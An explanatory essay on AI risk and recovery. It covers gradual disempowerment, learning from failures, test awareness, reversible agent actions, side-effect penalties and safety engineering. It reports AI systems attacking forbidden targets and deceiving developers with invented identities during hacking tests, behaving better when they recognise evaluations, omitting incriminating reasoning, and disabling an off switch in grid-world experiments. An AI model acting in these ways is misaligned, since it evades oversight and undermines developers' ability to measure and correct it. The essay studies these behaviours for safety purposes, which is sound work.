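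Attempts to repair one institution may weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people would be protected from poverty but would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have more money to spend on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore describe the eventual loss of human influence as "effectively irreversible".

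"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring the loss of human influence before it becomes severe, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. It also proposes requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue progressively. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Making each AI system follow its developers' intentions wouldn't be enough, because every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

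The argument is stronger on why people's influence would decline than on why they could never regain it. Employers and governments already have reasons to replace people with cheaper and more obedient systems, but Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which influence is critically compromised as an open research question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment or political unrest might interrupt that progress while people still had the power to change course.

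A slow decline can also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. An investigator might blame that event, even though people would have recovered from the same event ten years earlier.

### Malfunctions in a vulnerable society

Carlsmith's cases involve AI systems that seek power. Stix and colleagues argue that an ordinary malfunction could also cause a loss of control if people had already given an AI system too much access. They call this a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing.

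An unrecoverable failure could start with a conflict between the system's goals and people's intentions, or with a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended. In one harmless malfunction, some older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when asked about a certain string of characters, because the string was so rare in their training. The developers hadn't planned this, and nobody knew about it until users came across it by chance. A similar fault in a system that ran a power grid could do serious damage.

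Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a state of vulnerability, partly because companies and governments that give AI systems more access will gain an advantage over those that don't. They argue that solving the problem of conflicting goals would not make this state safe, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. Changing a system or its permissions also creates new ways for it to fail, so they describe every deployment as "a roll of the dice". If society can't avoid the state of vulnerability, they recommend using testing, monitoring, technical restrictions and emergency plans to hold it in permanent suspension.

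This argument identifies a real danger that the usual account of a hostile superintelligence leaves out. But its conclusion that a loss of control is very likely covers losses that people can still contain as well as extinction. A malfunctioning system also has no reason to hide the fault or resist repair, so a pure malfunction is much less likely than a deliberate takeover to make recovery impossible. It could do so if the system controlled something that did irreversible damage at once, such as a nuclear arsenal, or if the same fault struck many essential systems together. Copies of one model share its faults, so the second possibility becomes more serious as more organisations rely on the same few models.

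Stix and colleagues give no probability for a malfunction, so their claim that one will eventually happen has the same weakness as Yampolskiy's claim that every safeguard eventually fails.

### Whether smaller failures teach enough

People sometimes succeed at a complex task on the first real attempt. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, for which engineers first practised in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI is over whether developers can do the same, and he notes that they can still learn from every failure people survive.

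Optimists expect developers to make many attempts they could recover from before the "first critical try," the first one where failure would be permanent. They argue that today's AI systems are already fairly general but still far too weak to disempower humanity, so developers have been making such attempts for years.

How useful the series would be depends on whether weak systems make attempts that fail. Suppose developers build five systems, one after another, whose chances of succeeding in a takeover would be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Each has a 10% chance of having goals that would lead it to try.

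| When such a system tries | First attempt fails and people are warned | First attempt succeeds | No attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever its chances | 29% | 12% | 59% |
| Only if its chance of success is at least 50% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

A warning is more than twice as likely as a final failure if systems try regardless of their chances, but less than half as likely if they wait for better odds. If they do wait, we could infer little about the next, stronger system from a long period without attempts.

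Smaller failures have already changed how developers assess risk and test their models. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it had not built training environments to match this test, so Astra's result probably came from its more general training against cheating.

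However, Astra's restraint in one test didn't fully carry over to another. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes by inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside projects in two of 500 runs. These results show that developers can learn from a failure and greatly reduce similar ones, but that a tested improvement can fall far short in a slightly different situation.

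### Hubinger's reasons to expect harder problems

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but doesn't find this very reassuring, mainly because people can still check the models' work. If a reviewer can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can correct the problem and try again. Once a system does things too complex for any reviewer to understand, developers can no longer learn from its failures this way.

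Hubinger also returned to three ways in which he had thought, in early 2024, that training might produce dangerous goals:

- Training a model to predict text might be enough by itself. He had given this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic, and lowered it to 1–5% because larger models hadn't shown the problem.
- Further training might accidentally favour a misaligned "persona", or character that the model plays. He had given this a 10–15% chance. Developers have since seen such personas, but these were easy to catch because they stated their intentions in their written reasoning. He expects more capable models to hide them better.
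- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might favour systems that gather resources and influence. He had given this a 20–25% chance, and it still worried him most in 2025. Developers had done little training of this kind, so the lack of failures wasn't evidence that it was safe.

The probabilities are personal judgements, but the first estimate shows that evidence can move them in either direction. The third shows why years without a disaster shouldn't count as successful tests if nobody has yet done the thing that is supposed to be dangerous. Developers may have done more training on long tasks since he wrote, and if so, newer models would provide better evidence.

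He recommends studying "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault. Because they know the fault is there, they can check whether their methods detect and remove it. This gives them some practice with failures that haven't yet occurred naturally. It's still unclear whether a planted fault resembles one that arises on its own in a more capable system.

### Causing a failure as a warning

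If small failures are instructive, it might seem sensible to let one happen, or even to cause one. *AI Safety* (2024) supports part of this idea with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would only help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse it and let her break a few bones near the ground. Similarly, safety measures that just delay an AI failure could make it worse, because the system would be more powerful by then.

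The argument is easiest to accept if the fall is certain. Suppose a fall from high up is 100 times as bad as one from near the ground. Chalk is then worth giving if it reduces the chance of a fall to less than 1%. A higher chance is acceptable if reaching the top is valuable enough. Safety research isn't much like chalk, because it may also show people how to avoid the fall or persuade them to stop climbing.

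The example gives even less support to causing a failure on purpose. A real accident would harm people who hadn't agreed to take part, and a system released to cause limited damage might cause more. If everyone recovered quickly, the public might conclude that AI failures are always manageable. People who learned that the accident was staged might dismiss it as a trick. Researchers can learn much of the same lesson from a model organism in a secure laboratory, at far lower risk.

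### Whether models behave the same when they recognise a test

People can learn from a test only if its results apply outside it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test could distort the result in either direction. It might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

The latest models often recognise tests. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested Astra before its release. At one high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days to test the model.

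Anthropic's models show a similar trend. The company reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated significantly more often than earlier models that it was aware of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined signals inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the system card links this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card contains little or no information on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other results for the effect of awareness.

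The measured effect varies a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots, compared cases in which a model's reasoning suggested it suspected a test with cases in which it didn't.

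| Model | What researchers counted | No mention of a test | Told of or suspecting a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | 34% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unsafe robot tasks | 39% | 24% |

The two Claude results come from an experiment, so the added line probably caused the change, though peralice tested it in only one environment and calls the work tentative. The DeepSeek result is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it then carried out the hazardous instruction.

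Other studies also disagree about how much test awareness affects models' behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned actions became more likely in some cases. A summary titled *Evaluation Awareness* reports that doing the same in the later Mythos Preview increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

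OpenAI also checked whether test recognition could explain Astra's improvement over Sol. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of its coding tool. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and this comparison is better evidence of it than a good score on an obviously artificial test.

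Unstated awareness could still explain some of it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* treats stated awareness as only a lower bound on actual awareness, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that models may behave more safely because of what they have learned about tests, without ever mentioning it. This is a particular concern with Astra because OpenAI found that it omits incriminating information from its written reasoning more often than Sol does.

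None of these results shows that current models are hiding a plan to take over. A model may behave better in a test for the same reason that a driver is more careful during a driving exam. A false belief about being in a test may also have contributed to real misbehaviour in earlier security incidents. The UK AI Security Institute notes that in these incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do.

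The main problem with more capable systems is that developers would lose the means of correcting their test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it doesn't recognise as tests and in 2% of those it does, roughly the same ratio as for Fable 5.2. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate is 6%. Developers who can tell which tests it recognised can find the true rate of 10% from the others. If it recognises every test, they measure 2% and have no unrecognised tests from which to find the true rate.

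Hubinger thinks interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could preserve this comparison. A more capable model may be better at acting well in a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at avoiding thoughts about the test. Anthropic's internal measurements are an early version of this approach. Such measurements would have to keep working on systems that recognise nearly every test, and developers can check whether they work only on models whose hidden faults are already known.

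## Keeping an AI agent's actions reversible

Testing can't remove every mistake, especially if a model recognises the tests, so developers also need ways to limit and undo the mistakes an AI agent makes in use. They can restrict its access, separate test systems from live ones, simulate its actions, and require approval for irreversible steps. If it still makes a mistake, people may be able to cancel a deletion, restore a backup or roll the system back. Software engineers used all of these practices long before language models, but an agent chooses its own commands and can run hundreds before anyone reads the first.

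### Least privilege and Apollo's framework

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. This prevents even mistakes nobody predicted, because an agent with no access to the customer database can't delete it. The principle fails if access is broader than it looks, as with the token in the PocketOS deletion. It also fails if the agent can break through the restriction, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

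Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research apply the principle to loss of control. They recommend that policymakers and companies examine three things about an AI system.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment context | The system's task and the setting in which it works | Transliterating old documents for an army is much less risky than helping it choose targets |
| Affordances | The resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world | Internet access, an email account, a way to run code |
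| Permissions | What the system may do with those affordances | It may read posts on a social media site but not publish any |

Reviewers first decide whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They then remove every affordance the task doesn't need and restrict the remaining ones through permissions. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses regardless of the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

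The framework's main advantage is that people can use it without knowing which capabilities make a model dangerous, which researchers disagree about. It also fits the PocketOS deletion fairly well. The context seemed harmless, but the agent could reach the hosting company over the internet (an affordance) and had a token that allowed deletion (a permission). Removing either would have prevented the deletion.

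There is competitive pressure to loosen such restrictions, and Stix and colleagues expect that a more advanced system might also persuade people to grant it more access or find a way around the limits.

### Test environments and simulation

A separate test environment catches mistakes that show up when the agent's work runs. It doesn't protect the live system if something connects the two, as folder links did when Claude Code deleted a developer's live files.

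Simulation lets developers see what an action would do before the agent takes it. *POLAR* describes ToolEmu, which imitates the agent's tools in a sandbox before deployment. Other systems do a "dry run" of a single command, which reports errors without changing anything. A dry run can catch a malformed command, but not a valid command aimed at the wrong database.

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that most checks share this weakness because they look for evidence that an action is right. Their procedure, BLACKSWAN, makes the agent look for evidence that the action is wrong. Before any action that changes something, the agent predicts the intended effect, lists specific ways the action could be mistaken, and tests each one using what it has already seen or new read-only commands. It acts only if every suspicion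 proves unfounded. The procedure beat stronger baselines that also had extended reasoning or worked examples. It still depends on the agent thinking of the right suspicion, and an agent that is sure a database belongs to the test environment may never check.

### Approval for irreversible steps

An approval step pauses the agent until a person agrees to an action. It catches mistakes that are obvious to someone who knows the situation, such as a proposal to delete a folder the user needs.

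Approval can also stop an agent from "repairing" work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that users falsely accuse of making mistakes, and that may then confess and undo good work. In the study, a gate blocked rollbacks, deletions and similar actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed again. For two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the combined over-correction rate fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule requiring evidence, with no gate to enforce it, did nearly as well at 13.2%. The gate is still the safer choice for serious actions because an agent can ignore a written rule. The experiment is also a reason to check rollbacks as carefully as deletions.

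The main weakness of approval is that people get used to saying yes. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees one harmful request every five days, among 999 harmless ones. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day, and few people would keep that up for months. If only five of the 200 actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, the reading takes two and a half minutes a day.

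Asking for approval less often is clearly better, but someone has to rate the requests correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi found that such ratings depend heavily on judgement. An unnecessary request takes only a little of the reviewer's time, so tools with disputed ratings should require approval.

Human approval is also likely to become a weaker safeguard as agents become more capable. A reviewer who can't understand an action has to rely on the agent's description of it, and a misaligned agent could make a harmful step sound routine.

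### Delayed deletion and isolated backups

If the agent deletes something anyway, delaying the permanent erasure gives people time to notice. The simplest way to do this is to move the data somewhere else and erase it later. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices in time or if the agent can delete the data immediately another way, as in the PocketOS deletion.

An isolated backup is a copy that the agent's credentials can't reach. It protects against deletions that take effect immediately, and against corruption if somebody notices it before the last good copy expires. PocketOS's own backups were not isolated. A backup can also fail without any agent touching it, as the one for *The Challenge* did, so the owner needs to practise restoring from it.

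Restoring from a scheduled backup loses whatever changed since the last copy. *CoAgent* (2026) avoids this by building every tool in three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves whatever an undo would need, such as a database's structure and rows. The second carries out the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. The saved copy disappears when the agent's session ends, so ordinary backups are still needed.

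### Rollback in Stratus

Rollback returns a whole system to an earlier saved state. It can repair a mistake that involved many steps, as long as the system recorded all of them.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made rollback central to a group of AI agents that repair cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, and neither can change anything. A third attempts the repair, and a fourth undoes the attempt if it makes matters worse. To decide this, the system calculates a severity score before and after each attempt:

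severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a total crash has infinite severity. Each attempt can contain up to 20 commands. Severity may rise partway through, because a repair often has to take something offline first. Stratus keeps the changes if severity goes from 12 to 18 and then to 9, but restores the starting state if it goes from 15 to 24 and then to 30. It also rejects destructive commands that it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, Stratus moves it to a backup volume instead.

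Chen, Pan and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o on 13 simulated cloud failures and then removed parts of the design.

| Version | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15%) |

Thirteen problems is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation, since each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. Stratus also repaired nine of the 18 failures in a second benchmark, but this is weaker evidence because in eight problems it exploited simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected components. A real hardware fault or wrong setting would usually remain after a restart.

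Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity visible between attempts never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo is exact, which they admit is hard to achieve. The proof also covers only what the severity score measures. A repair that deleted old customer records might set off no alerts, and Stratus would then keep the change.

After a rollback, an agent also needs a record of what it has already tried. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and environment but keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so the agent doesn't repeat its mistake.

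### Recovering when the outcome is unknown

Stratus can always check the state of the system it is repairing, but many agents work through outside services and may not know whether an action succeeded. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for 1,200. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice.

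Sah and colleagues tested models in 12 simulated workflows, such as wire transfers and database changes, running each task once normally and once with a fault of this kind. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they could do a task normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Newer models did no better. When the software simply retried after an error, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21% of such cases and GLM-5.2 in 22%. Gemini duplicated an action in 66% of its runs.

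These results probably reflect the software around the models more than the models themselves, because the retries followed a fixed rule. The most effective fix was also in the software. It used idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. Only some of the simulated services supported these keys at first, and the two newer models recovered 33% of the time with them. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12 workflows, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

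Keys don't help with an action that stops halfway. In four workflows with this fault, simple retries and keys failed every time. Checking the state before retrying worked in 26% of cases, all in one workflow where the agent could see the unfinished change and complete it.

### Training an agent to avoid irreversible changes

All of these safeguards work from outside the agent. Researchers have also tried to make agents cautious in themselves, mostly using reinforcement learning.

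An early method was *Leave No Trace*, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2017. An agent learned two policies at once, one for doing the task and one for returning to the starting state. If an action would have made the return too unlikely, the return policy took over before the agent could take it. In simulated control tasks, this greatly reduced how often a person had to reset the environment.

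*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) identified two problems with judging actions by whether the agent can return to the starting state. First, breaking one vase makes the return impossible, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the rest. Second, the world changes by itself. If a diner eats some sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to stop the diner from eating.

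Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state, and the sum covers every state *x* in the set *S* of all possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β × *d*, where β sets how much side effects matter.

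The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues compared three in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour with relative reachability |
| --- | --- |
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | In most versions, the agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
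| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure lost opportunities by goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them:

*R*ₐᵤₚ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

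*R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*. *Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal *i* after that action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and can either go straight through a vase, for a task reward of 1, or walk around it, for 0.9. The robot can be on either side of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is whole but only two once it is broken, so the relative reachability penalty for breaking it is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

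For Turner and colleagues' method, suppose the two auxiliary goals are polishing the vase and reaching a far corner, and the robot could earn 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase changes these values to 0 and 12, since the robot ends up nearer the corner. The penalty is (10 + 2) / 20 = 0.6. Walking around changes them to 10 and 11, for a penalty of 0.05. With β and λ both at 0.5, the totals are:

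| Route | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the vase | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Around it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

Both methods make the robot walk around the vase, but only if the weight is above about 0.18, so the designer still has to choose a suitable weight.

Relative reachability also becomes less sensitive as the damage grows. With ten vases, breaking one makes half the states unreachable and breaking all ten makes 99.9% unreachable, so ten times the damage gets only about twice the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but someone would have to decide which states matter.

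### The off switch

The penalty for breaking the vase included 2 points for getting closer to the corner. Turner and colleagues penalised gains like this as well as losses to give the agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. An agent about to be switched off for good can achieve almost none of its auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch makes them achievable again, and a penalty only on losses would not discourage this.

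The off-switch test was one of five, each set in a small grid world. The others checked whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, undo its own good work or interfere with something already under way. An agent that used the full method and planned nine steps ahead passed all five. An ordinary learning agent failed three, including the off-switch test. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to pass the crate test.

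A simpler version that didn't plan ahead disabled the switch. Shutdown was two steps away, so one step after disabling the switch, the agent was barely better off than if it had done nothing. With Turner and colleagues' settings and an auxiliary goal of staying on, the simpler version would calculate a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The method therefore works only if the agent predicts the consequences of its actions far enough ahead.

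Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. If an agent is driving on a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent judged against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### What followed the grid worlds

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues tried to train an agent to recognize irreversible actions from experience. They trained a model to predict which of two observations came first. If it can always predict the order correctly, something irreversible probably happened in between, just as a viewer can tell when a film of a breaking glass is running backwards. The agent then avoided actions that seemed irreversible. In simple simulated environments, this eliminated the side effects the researchers were testing for. But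 a predictable order doesn't prove irreversibility. If an agent always opens a door and never closes it, opening the door will look irreversible.

Turner restated his method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). These methods are all hard to apply to language-model agents. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of possible states. Krakovna and colleagues call this intractable beyond grid worlds, and nobody can list the possible states of a company's computers.

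*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes part of this obstacle. It replaces the auxiliary goals with any scoring function the designer chooses, and it adjusts λ while the agent works. This guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The guarantee helps with recoverable mistakes but not much with irrecoverable ones.

### Whether language-model agents notice the risk

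Today's language-model agents mostly rely on their own judgement about when to stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes one that assumed the amount and the account for a transfer and sent the entire balance of $2,350.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this kind of judgement more systematically. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the agent can't undo the cancellation. There are two reservations under that name, and the researchers varied how much the search result revealed about this. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking, averaged over all 16 tasks. The earlier agents are 36 models from many companies, and the newest are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

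| What the search shows | Earlier agents | Newest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The newest models improved when given a count of two reservations. They always looked up the second one and then never cancelled either. But when the search hid the second reservation completely, they did no better than the older agents. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between the two situations, it must act equally often in both unless it asks the user first. More intelligence doesn't help, and a human approver who saw the same search result would probably make the same mistake.

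The remedy is better tools. When Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a standard test of retail agents, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. After the researchers changed the lookup tool to require the customer's street, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing their action, the agents that had been cautious acted more often. Of the 12 agents that went ahead despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. The tool is of little use if nobody knows that the action may need to be reversed.

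An agent may also recognise a harm and cause it anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that use websites, in tasks where a recorded fact about a person made the requested action harmful. When shown the relevant pages and asked about them, the models stated the fact correctly in 84–95% of tasks. They said the agent should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact was on the current page, but in only 2–14% if it was in an email they had read several screens earlier. With extended reasoning, agents sometimes worked out the danger and still confirmed the action. Tools should therefore repeat the important facts on the final confirmation page.

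### Emails, payments and disclosures

Rollback can't undo effects that have left the system. An agent can delete its copy of an email, but the recipient can still read theirs. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every online service state how far its actions can be undone, since some can be undone only for a limited time and others can be undone but not refunded. When an action depends on several services, the earliest deadline applies. For example, if an agent books a flight that the user can cancel for one day and a hotel that they can cancel for a week, the user has one day to cancel the whole trip.

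The best available protection against actions that cannot be undone is to hold them back. *CoAgent*, which coordinates several agents working at once, labels emails and payments as unrecoverable. It blocks them until every agent earlier in the queue has finished, so that nothing those agents do can require undoing them. This prevents conflicts between agents, but it does not stop an agent from sending an email that was a bad idea to begin with.

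### Harm that builds up over many steps

A series of reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. If an agent takes 100 steps and people have an independent 99% chance of undoing each one, the chance of undoing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Steps that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarises them and posts the summary to the team's chat. Together, these steps can leak the key. A reviewer who approves the chat message may not know where its contents came from.

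A system called Cordon waits until the end of a task before making anything permanent. It changes files in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which information went into each result. It then checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it. In 45 risky test workflows, an unprotected agent caused the harm every time. Defences modelled on existing products prevented the harm in 14 workflows and detected it afterwards in five, while Cordon prevented it in all 45.

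The perfect score probably overstates how well Cordon would work in practice, because its developers built the tests around the types of risk its rules cover. The basic design is still sound, since a check that examines only one step can't detect a harm that depends on several steps together.

However, Cordon's checks stop at the end of each task. An agent that gained one small permission in each of 50 tasks could pass 50 separate checks and end up with access that nobody would have approved all at once. To catch this, someone has to review the agent's total access. Stix and colleagues recommend doing so at fixed intervals and whenever the risks change.

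## Engineering for failures that must never happen

A backup can restore a database, but it can't undo a death, and if a failure leaves no one in control, no one can repair the damage. Engineers who design reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have long tried to make irreparable failures impossible or extremely rare, and to show in advance that they have succeeded. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies applied many of the same practices to AI.

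### Removing the hazard

Chemical engineers call it "inherently safer design" when they remove a danger instead of guarding against it. A factory that replaces a toxic solvent with water can't leak the solvent, even if every alarm fails and every operator makes a mistake.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, come close to this for an AI agent that manages a calendar. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. A second AI model could check outgoing emails for private details, but this would only make leaks rarer, not prevent them all. Doshi and colleagues instead propose labelling each piece of data as private or public and having a program outside the agent block any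 email containing data that the recipient shouldn't see.

Doshi and colleagues checked the idea on a formal model of the agent and its tools, using software that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a good test score, but it applies only to the model, because the program to enforce the rules had not been built. The result also depends on correct labels, since the rule would let the appointment through if a tool wrongly marked it as public. Doshi and colleagues limit the method to agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that does everything.

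Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would remove a much larger hazard by building a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider it promising but expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt developers to build something else. They also warn that goals might still emerge in a sufficiently capable system, and that even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone who wants to do harm.

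### Margins and safe states

When engineers can't remove a danger, they leave a safety margin, for example by designing a bridge for several times the heaviest load they expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this works poorly for software. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will almost certainly hold 39, so one test at a high load covers all the lighter ones. Software can respond completely differently to two nearly identical inputs, and it usually fails because of an unusual combination of events rather than too much of any one thing. Neural networks have the same problem. Williams and Yampolskiy mention image classifiers that fail when a single pixel changes.

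AI developers can still leave a margin when they judge a model's capabilities. OpenAI did this when it tightened security for Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The margin protects against errors in measuring capability, but nobody knows how large those errors are, so nobody can work out how wide it should be.

A fail-safe state is a harmless condition that a system falls into when something breaks. For example, a railway signal that loses power should turn red. An airliner has no such state in mid-air, so its designers have to build it to keep flying after a failure. For most AI products today, "off" is a safe state, but it stops being one when a hospital or a power grid can't run without the system. An operator that wants to preserve a fail-safe state therefore has to keep staff who can do the work by hand, which costs money every year and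 seems unnecessary until the system fails.

### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers rarely trust a single safeguard. They use defence in depth, which means several safeguards, each of which should be able to prevent the accident alone. In psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Dung and Mai note that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted defence in depth.

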